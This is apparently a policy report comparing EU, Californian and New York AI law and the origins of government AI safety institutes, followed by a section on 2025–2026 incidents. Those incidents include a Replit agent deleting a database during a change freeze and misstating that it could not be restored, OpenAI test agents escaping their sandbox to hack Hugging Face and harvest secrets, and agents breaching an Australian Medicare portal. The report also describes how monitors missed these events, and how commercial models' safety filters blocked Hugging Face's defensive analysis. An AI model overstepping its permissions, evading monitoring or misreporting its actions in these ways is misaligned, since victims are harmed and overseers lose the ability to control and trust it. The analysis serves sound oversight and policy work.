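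Commission officials disagree. One said that the Commission would not apply the rules to testing alone, but that the Act does apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case (quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* adds that the research exemption doesn't extend to tests in real-world conditions. Bloomberg's sources argued instead that the break-outs could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this argument some support because it requires developers to address risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.

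The exemption also seems weaker if the model being tested was already on sale in Europe, because its developer has then placed it on the market. But the argument shows how the Act's origins limit it. Drawing the line at the moment of sale works for a lift, which can't hurt passengers while it is still in the factory, but an AI agent can attack another company before anyone has sold it.

### The ordinary rules arrived later

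The rules for high-risk uses, which were the core of the 2021 proposal, were due to apply from August 2026. The technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready, and in July the EU postponed the rules. They will now apply to most high-risk uses, such as hiring and exams, from December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from August 2028.

The Commission will therefore have supervised the most dangerous models for 16 months before it and national authorities can enforce the rules on exam-marking software, so officials can't have learned to supervise the models by practising on the software. They have some experience with the Act's bans, which cover a few practices. One of them, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*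 (2026) reports that the Commission wrote to Apple, Google and Meta about such apps the same day, using its powers under a separate law on online platforms.

### Statutes written for catastrophe

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against mass casualties, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. His first objection was close to the EU's original view that risk depends on use.

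Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, drew on the history of tobacco and energy companies that knew about the dangers of their products and kept quiet. It recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, follows much of this advice.

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or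 evading its developer's or user's control.

Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and manage these risks. The framework must cover models that a company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Companies also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of that internal use. SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act on internal use because it applies even to models that aren't on the market.

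New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53 before she signed it in December. The final law keeps a shorter reporting deadline than SB 53 and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 also targets developers of the most capable models, and it requires independent audits, which California and New York don't.

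| | EU systemic-risk tier | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, if higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
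| Can officials have a model withdrawn? | Yes | No | No |
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, but would risk $1 million for a violation in California. The Californian fine is probably too small to affect its decision whether to release a model. Bad publicity, or an employee who uses the whistleblower protections, might matter more.

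SB 53 also shows how a law written only for catastrophe can easily miss the smaller events that would give warning of one. Developers have to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They also have to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. They might not have to report an agent that breaks into another company's servers but injures nobody. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader, and the Code includes a category for cybersecurity breaches.

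### What the ordinary rules contributed

The older European law helped most by providing legal authority. The AI Act was partway through the legislature when ChatGPT appeared, so negotiators could add a tier for the most capable models without starting again. The Commission also had long experience of supervising large companies. The AI Act follows the pattern of the Commission's competition cases, in which it sends simple requests for information, then binding ones, and sets fines as a share of turnover. That experience came mostly from cartels and mergers, with little from harms caused by AI.

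New York made a similar choice when it put its new office under a financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services. Since 2017, the department has required banks and insurers to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline the RAISE Act sets for AI developers. Its officials know how to follow up on late reports and judge whether a company follows its security plan. California sends reports under SB 53 to its Office of Emergency Services, which deals mostly with wildfires and earthquakes. That office should be good at responding to a disaster but will need help to understand what a misbehaving model did.

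The EU had to find most of its expertise elsewhere. In June 2026, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Their skills are a good example of transfer, but from defending computers against human attackers, an older field than chatbots. The Commission also appointed 60 outside experts to a Scientific Panel (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, monitoring and AI that improves itself, according to the Commission.

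The AI Office also relies on the same staff to address ordinary harms and catastrophic risks. Soares reports that its compliance team has 34 people. The office now has to pursue training-data summaries and help enforce the ban on sexual images while it investigates escaped agents. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI safety rules, estimated that only about 35 people work on enforcement. She wants them to focus on the few companies with the most capable models, and not to neglect biological weapons or loss of control just because there has been no visible "warning shot". The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, but hiring them depends on the EU's 2027 budget.

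The older framework did not save the EU time overall. SB 53 took effect 37 months after ChatGPT's release, even though California had vetoed its first attempt. The EU could enforce its rules on the most capable models only after 44 months, despite having proposed the Act 19 months before ChatGPT's release. Some of that delay came from the EU law's greater ambition, since California's duties are lighter and its fines far smaller. But EU negotiators also spent much of 2022 and 2023 trying to fit general-purpose models into categories meant for hiring software, and the Commission is now defending a definition that uses the moment of sale as its cutoff.

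### Companies that assess themselves

Critics complain that both routes leave most of the assessment to the developer. Under the Code of Practice, a company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk and then decides whether its model meets them. Under SB 53, it writes its own framework, so a company with low standards could publish a weak one, follow it exactly and comply with the law.

In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, three policy organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on "self-declarations". According to Uuk, they want the EU to develop its own ways to check companies' claims, including how much computing power they used and how their models performed in tests. Developers also have to tell the Commission when they cross the threshold for the top tier,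 so membership of that tier depends partly on their honesty.

Defenders of this approach reply that nobody outside the companies knows enough yet to write detailed standards for systems that change every few months. A detailed rule written in 2023 would probably have covered chatbots and missed agents. The approach also makes a company's promises binding. Before these laws, a developer could publish a safety policy and quietly ignore it. In California, the attorney general can now seek penalties if a developer does this or makes misleading claims about catastrophic risk. Employees who report a serious danger have legal protection. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened its own channel for whistleblowers.

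The reply is reasonable, but it works only if someone checks what companies report. A regulator that can't test a model has to judge a company by its paperwork, and the auditors in California's companion-chatbot law may end up in the same position. Airline safety investigators can compare a report with the flight recorder. The AI Office could do something similar, since it can demand access to a model and test it with help from its lead scientific adviser. But by early December 2026, it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only questions.

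## Where government AI safety institutes came from

The EU's AI Office can order a developer to reduce a risk. Most other governments with a specialist body have an AI safety institute, which can test models but can't make anyone act on the results. These institutes work more closely on catastrophic risks than any other public body, so their origins are a fair test of the practice argument, which holds that coping with everyday harms prepares governments for larger ones. If it is right, the institutes should have grown out of the agencies that handle fraud, privacy or consumer protection, or at least have hired from them.

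### Britain's taskforce

Britain moved first, creating the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that it received £100 million. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just warned in the Financial Times against a race to build "God-like AI".

The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, when the taskforce published its first progress report. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) warned, for example, that models good at writing software could increase the threat of cyberattacks and that models good at biology could increase biological threats. It wanted a neutral third party to test models so that AI companies would not be "marking their own homework".

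In November 2023, at the Bletchley Park AI summit, Rishi Sunak's government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept another part of the taskforce's job, finding uses for AI in public services (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*).

The founding document is DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. It was to test models for four things:

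- abilities that could help criminals or weapon-makers
- effects on society, such as psychological harm, bias and loss of privacy
- weaknesses in the safeguards
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving operators or copying themselves

The institute's remit included everyday harms from the start, though the taskforce had begun with larger fears. DSIT cited chatbots that had encouraged harmful actions as one reason for concern. The government's launch statement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, covered risks from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely".

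The AI Safety Institute had no legal powers. DSIT wrote that the institute was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Companies would share information voluntarily. By early 2024, the institute reported that it had begun testing models before their release.

### From safety to security

In February 2025, the Labour government renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kraus treats this as a retreat from the 2023 promise to study bias and misinformation. The new remit still included some everyday harms, such as the crimes of fraud and child sexual abuse, but the institute dropped the most politically contentious harms and kept the catastrophic ones. It also continued to address loss of control. Its first research fund after the renaming, worth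 £5 million, covered human oversight of autonomous systems, according to SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*.

The institute's funding has been steady for a new government body. DSIT planned to spend £66 million on it in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. In October 2026, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had caused security incidents during testing, the government promised an extra £120 million (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

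Its powers have not grown with its budget. It still depends on companies to let it test their models, but it has influence inside government. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Published safety reports on recent OpenAI and Anthropic models list several vulnerabilities that it found.

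That influence partly depends on the companies' goodwill, which a regulator can't count on. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. If ministers gave it the power to block a release, companies might show it only what the law required, but without that power, a company can ignore what it finds. The institute remains a research body, although the government announced plans in October 2026 to adjust legislation and improve its response to AI incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

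### The American institute

The Biden administration announced its AI Safety Institute the day before Britain launched its own. The Commerce Department put the US institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that has set measurement standards since 1901. The institute's founding tasks were to write standards for testing the safety and security of AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content, which matters mainly for preventing fraud and misinformation.

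The US AI Safety Institute had little legal power even under President Biden. His executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the Commerce Department, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2025, the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called CAISI "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

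CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump later told the federal government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By late October 2026 the centre had accordingly been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the centre's mandate is to make voluntary testing agreements with developers, evaluate American and foreign models, and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. It has to focus on "demonstrable risks", and the examples given are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list leaves out bias and misinformation, as in Britain, and also loss of control.

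The word "demonstrable" could cause problems, because the British institute's original purpose was to avoid surprises, and a body that waits until a risk is demonstrable will respond too late to some risks. The word is still a sensible guard against speculation, and the centre can demonstrate a good deal in tests before anyone is hurt. In practice the centre has also gone a little beyond its list. NIST has announced its guidance on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and evaluation, the stages at which the 2026 break-outs happened.

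The US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer puts this year's total at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year loan. It also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. In September 2026, OpenAI committed 100 times the centre's $10 million annual budget to cyber-defence.

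Even so, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models were able to do. That month, it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Politics has since made the results less useful. In April, the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, although its website has one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month. Two former officials told the Associated Press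 that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the findings could be softened to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

The government can also ignore the centre. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the centre seems to have tested the model only days earlier. Transformer concluded that the decision came out of a struggle between the president's advisers and that the testing had little effect on it.

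Testing remains voluntary. Trump's executive order of June 2026 asked agencies to design a scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and it explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would give the centre a basis in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million but would not let it compel anyone.

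In November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would make testing compulsory. Developers would have to submit covered models for review before release and generally follow the reviewers' recommendations. But the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, would conduct the reviews instead of CAISSI. Neither bill had become law by the start of December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect AI to be high on their agenda, though it is unclear what form that agenda will take.

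### The other institutes

Several governments copied the idea within about a year, usually by adding an institute to an organisation they already had.

| Body | Created | Parent organisation | Can it order a developer to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | Science department | No |
| United States | November 2023 | NIST, in the Commerce Department | No |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | No |
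| EU AI Office | February 2024 | European Commission | Yes |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | No |
| Canada | November 2024 | Industry department | No |
| South Korea | November 2024 | A state electronics research institute | No |

The parent agency of Japan's institute works mainly on computer security and IT skills. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, and the institute mainly does research. Unlike these bodies, the AI Office enforces the AI Act.

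Singapore comes closest to what the practice argument would predict. In 2023, Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* listed it with Britain and the United States as a country with a new body for evaluating AI. But the official safety institute Singapore named the next year was an older research centre, the Digital Trust Centre. It had opened in 2022, before ChatGPT, to work on technologies for protecting data and building trust online, with S$50 million from a national research fund and the regulator of telecoms and media. An agency that handles everyday harms therefore did help to build an institute, though the institute has no frontier developer to supervise at home and the regulator mostly contributed money for university research.

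In late 2024, the United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes. Its members' first joint funding, more than $11 million, was for research on the risks of AI-generated content such as deepfakes. The institutes have therefore worked on everyday harms, but using testing skills they had already acquired for other reasons.

### Who supplied the expertise

The British and American institutes drew their skills mostly from AI companies, security agencies and NIST. A government's reason for founding an institute doesn't determine where its skills come from, since one created out of fear of bioweapons could still have learned from people who had spent years working on scams or biased software.

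Many of the senior technical staff came from the companies. Paul Christiano, the American centre's head of AI safety, once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, and Leung used to work on governance there. OpenAI might cite them as evidence for iterative deployment, since its staff learned by releasing models, but Christiano is a weak example because he left in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

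Security agencies supplied secret knowledge and some leadership. DSIT argued in 2023 that only governments could run some tests, because testers need sensitive information about weapons to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. In the United States, experts from several agencies take part in the centre's evaluations through a joint taskforce. NIST names the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies among its partners, but not the FTC.

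NIST is the best example of skills carrying over from ordinary AI problems to catastrophic risks. It had tested face recognition software for about two decades, and in 2019 it showed that many programs wrongly matched Asian and Black faces more often than white ones. Designing a fair test, running it on many companies' products and publishing comparable results are also useful skills for testing a model's knowledge of chemistry. But NIST isn't a regulator, and it learned these skills by measuring technology, not by handling complaints or enforcing rules.

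Regulators of existing harms served mainly as models for the institutes. For its work on AI's effects on society, the British institute planned to build on an advisory body on data ethics, two independent institutes and two academic programmes. DSIT also compared its plans for sharing information with established processes in cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety. More recently, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has joined the American effort as one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October 2026, although the director of national intelligence is in charge.

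### What ChatGPT's release contributed

This history counts against the claim that responding to everyday harms built the capacity governments now have for catastrophic risks. Fears about weapons and loss of control led governments to create the most important institutes, which hired people who already worked on those problems. The institutes' early plans also covered everyday harms, but governments cut back that part first.

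But the history also contains some of the best evidence for iterative deployment. Michelle Donelan, the minister who launched the British institute, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Sputnik frightened the United States into founding NASA in 1958 without hurting anyone. ChatGPT had also done little visible damage when Britain created its taskforce. Kraus reports that 58% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT within four months of its release, and that by late May 2023 Altman was testifying to Congress. OpenAI had made GPT-3, an earlier model, available to developers in 2020, but no government responded by creating a safety institute.

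OpenAI had predicted this kind of effect when it argued that gradual release would give policymakers time to understand AI. But this benefit is different from practice at handling harms. Governments learned from ChatGPT that AI was advancing faster than they had thought, which made them better able to notice a problem. They did not need to cope with its harms to learn this, and a convincing public demonstration might have taught them the same thing.

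ChatGPT's release also made work harder for the same institutions. Kraus reports that in the months that followed, Google's management declared a "code red", Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and Elon Musk began planning his own AI company. Faster competition gave the new institutes more powerful models to test and less time to test them. It also strengthened the companies and governments that saw safety work as an obstacle. In June 2025, two years after beginning work on a code of conduct for advanced AI, the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI that did not use the word "safety".

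## How institutions responded when AI agents acted without permission

Government institutes mostly test what AI models could do. Since 2025, companies and public agencies have also had to deal with AI agents that destroyed data or broke into computers without being asked. These incidents are the closest institutions have come to practicing for a loss of control, and they show how long institutions take to notice a misbehaving system and who can stop it.

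### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software on request. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database, along with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Its replies then wrongly indicated that he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it by hand.

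Lemkin noticed the damage himself and posted about it on social media. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones, make changes easier to undo, and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the case on its *SaaStr* page.

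Replit's response is how iterative deployment is supposed to work. The harm was recoverable, the victim noticed it, and the company that could fix the problem had a commercial reason to do so. Replit stopped relying on an instruction to protect live data and added a technical barrier, a lesson that also applies to more dangerous agents. But in the 2026 incidents, agents got past the barriers, and often nobody noticed for weeks.

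### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI internally tested a model that could work alone for very long periods and often looked for ways around restrictions instead of stopping. In one case, it published results on a public website after its operators had told it to post them only on the company's internal chat. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can interrupt it, then restored limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) presents this as a success for iterative deployment.

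OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The same day, its security staff worked out that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

OpenAI was testing those agents' hacking ability and had switched off many of the usual safeguards to see what they could do. The agents found ways onto the internet, exchanged messages with one another and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers instead of solving the problems inside the test environment.

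OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that staff had several chances to stop the company's AI agents before they got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged the messages, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed a shared software service. The security team rebuilt the service and restarted the tests without realising that the agents had been cooperating. By 8 July, the agents were back on the internet.

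Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which was flagged by its monitoring system, a tool that uses a language model to sort real threats from false alarms. The company shut the intruder out, replaced the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. When it announced the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI investigated only after another alert on 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

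For several days, one company knew about the attack but couldn't stop it at the source, while the company that could was unaware of it. No outside body was monitoring both companies.

OpenAI later found that its existing monitors, which scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It was using them on many training runs and on most of its employees' coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI had probably also built the session monitor for its long-running model by then, since it had restored access to that model several weeks before 20 July. One part of the company had therefore not learned from another part's experience with a similar problem in time to help. It is harder to expect an agency dealing with weapons to learn from a school or a bank.

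When Hugging Face tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, the commercial AI models it first used blocked its requests because their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender examining an attack from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Safeguards meant to stop everyday hackers had hindered people responding to a new kind of attack. Hugging Face advises other companies to prepare for emergencies by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves, which would be just as useful in a much larger attack.

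### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response to the breach from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs for similar behaviour. OpenAI told nobody in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Services Australia's staff found the message the next afternoon.

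Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September. It informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. It rated the impact as low because it had found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. A briefing for the responsible minister said the breach had no regulatory implications. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September. That day, someone in the minister's office had asked whether Services Australia had contacted the institute. Services Australia's head of security replied that it hadn't and offered to do so the following week.

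This would have been sensible handling for an ordinary software flaw. But the rating measured the harm done and didn't reflect what was new: an AI system had broken into a government computer without any person deciding that it should. Airlines similarly tend to overlook the significance of a near miss when it doesn't fit a category they already treat as dangerous. OpenAI made the same mistake. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and so wrote to their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

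Australian officials knew of the danger. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had issued a notice about the Hugging Face attack. It published another on 11 August (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), a day after the press reported that an AI assistant had booked gym classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The agency quickly turned publicised incidents into advice, but this general advice did not help anyone find the breach that had already happened.

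On 6 October, Kwon apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that Altman had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI's agents had entered at least five federal and state government websites, and the company had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

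He also said that OpenAI now tells affected organisations immediately, even if it doesn't yet understand what happened. In the week before the hearing, it had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. The faster notification is the clearest improvement in the series, although it is a single, self-reported case. The hack also suggests OpenAI's agents were still getting into other people's systems two months after the Hugging Face attack.

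### The other companies

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists more cases that came to light after OpenAI's disclosure in July. On 30 July, Anthropic said a review of 141,000 test runs had found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations, which it did not name. On 5 August, Meta said its Muse model had hacked another company, and blamed a mistake in the setup of a test by Irregular, an outside security firm. On 18 September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it.

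After one public case showed other developers what to look for, some of them searched for similar incidents. But outsiders often can't tell whose agent they are dealing with. In late September, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported that agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce was not confident enough to attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

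The delays in these cases ranged from two days to about four months.

| Case | Start | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI team sees agents using the internet, late May | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, 19 July | About 7 weeks |
| Hugging Face | Agents get into its servers, 11 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, 16 July | 5 days |
| Hugging Face | Agents get into its servers, 11 July | OpenAI identifies its own agents, 20 July | 9 days |
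| Medicare | Agent gets in, 19 June | OpenAI records the breach, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Medicare | OpenAI records the breach, by 12 August | OpenAI emails Services Australia, 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Medicare | OpenAI emails Services Australia, 10 September | Prime minister's office and AI Safety Institute learn of it, 19 September | 9 days |
| Google | Gemini breaks into three companies, May | Google discloses it, 18 September | About 4 months |
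| New South Wales | OpenAI agent's hack, around the end of September | OpenAI tells the state government | Within 48 hours |

The longest delays came before anyone outside the developer knew. Services Australia took four days, including a weekend, to shut the portal after reading the email.

Before the Hugging Face attack, tests by Britain's AI Security Institute had shown that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved, could sustain long hacking operations with many steps. OpenAI cited those tests in its first disclosure and concluded that the abilities also worked on real systems. But testing how well a model hacks on request doesn't show whether it will hack without being asked. The institute also had no power to order OpenAI to improve its test environment.

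### The attack on Britain's benefits system

On 27 November, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions announced that some of its online services were down, and later confirmed a cyberattack. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs three days later that its speed and nature indicated that AI tools had enabled it. The government has not named the attackers or the tools, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions against treating the government's assessment as a finished forensic finding.

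This case appears to be misuse, in which people attack a target with AI's help. Nothing published so far suggests that an agent went beyond its operators' wishes, so the attack doesn't belong with the other cases unless the investigation finds otherwise.

The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is still a useful comparison because the government had prepared for it. Burnham said that officials followed "a well-rehearsed plan" and took services offline as a precaution, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. The department kept paying benefits and pensions, and brought in 600 extra people to answer telephones. The National Cyber Security Centre says that recent AI-assisted attacks have exploited old weaknesses, but faster, more persistently and more cheaply. A plan for ordinary cyberattacks should therefore work reasonably well against them.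 Nobody in the Medicare case seems to have had a plan for an AI agent that a friendly company had accidentally let loose.

### Companies pause themselves

Companies responded faster than governments, partly because they controlled the models. OpenAI began stopping the hacking tests on 19 July and locked away the internal model that had done most of the damage. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and at the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI said this had come at a significant cost and delayed its research.

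OpenAI also changed its rules for alerts. For the most severe ones, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, on-call staff had let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule makes stopping the default, which an institution would also want if the next alert concerned something much worse. The change is a good example of learning from a near miss, although it applies only to OpenAI and depends on staff following the rule under pressure.

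In late September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

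Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period after training each model that advances the frontier. During that time, nobody at the company may use the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to give researchers time to study a new system before it helps build the next one.

Anthropic's delay is the most encouraging of these measures because the company says it was not reacting to a particular incident, although it had disclosed in July that its models had hacked three organisations. Six weeks is also a real sacrifice in an industry where, by Amodei's estimate, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But Anthropic decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough to resume in January, and a competitor can carry on in the meantime. Amodei concedes this and argues that voluntary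 commitments aren't sufficient, since one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others were careful.

### Inquiries by invitation

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face attack independently. Their 91-page report appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page technical report. OpenAI had limited their investigation to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

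That period includes the attack but leaves out the warnings of May and June, when staff could have prevented it, and most of the week in which the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network. Axios reports that the agents reached 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The public's knowledge of why OpenAI missed the signs therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

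According to The Decoder, METR has since set out what a full investigation would need. Investigators would establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents tried to deceive people or would have behaved worse in other circumstances. They would then trace the behaviour to its cause in training and check whether the company's fixes address that cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months and suggests using narrower inquiries to publish basic facts sooner. METR and Redwood had the access that OpenAI agreed to give them, whereas the law gives access to investigators of airliner crashes.

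### Hearings, an accord and unfinished bills

Authorities with existing powers acted first. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve documents. The EU's formal questions and the state lawsuits followed.

In September, President Trump signed an accord on AI with Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. It relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, though it leaves room for later regulation. The White House called the pledge "morally binding", but Senator Richard Blumenthal pointed out that companies could stop being morally bound.

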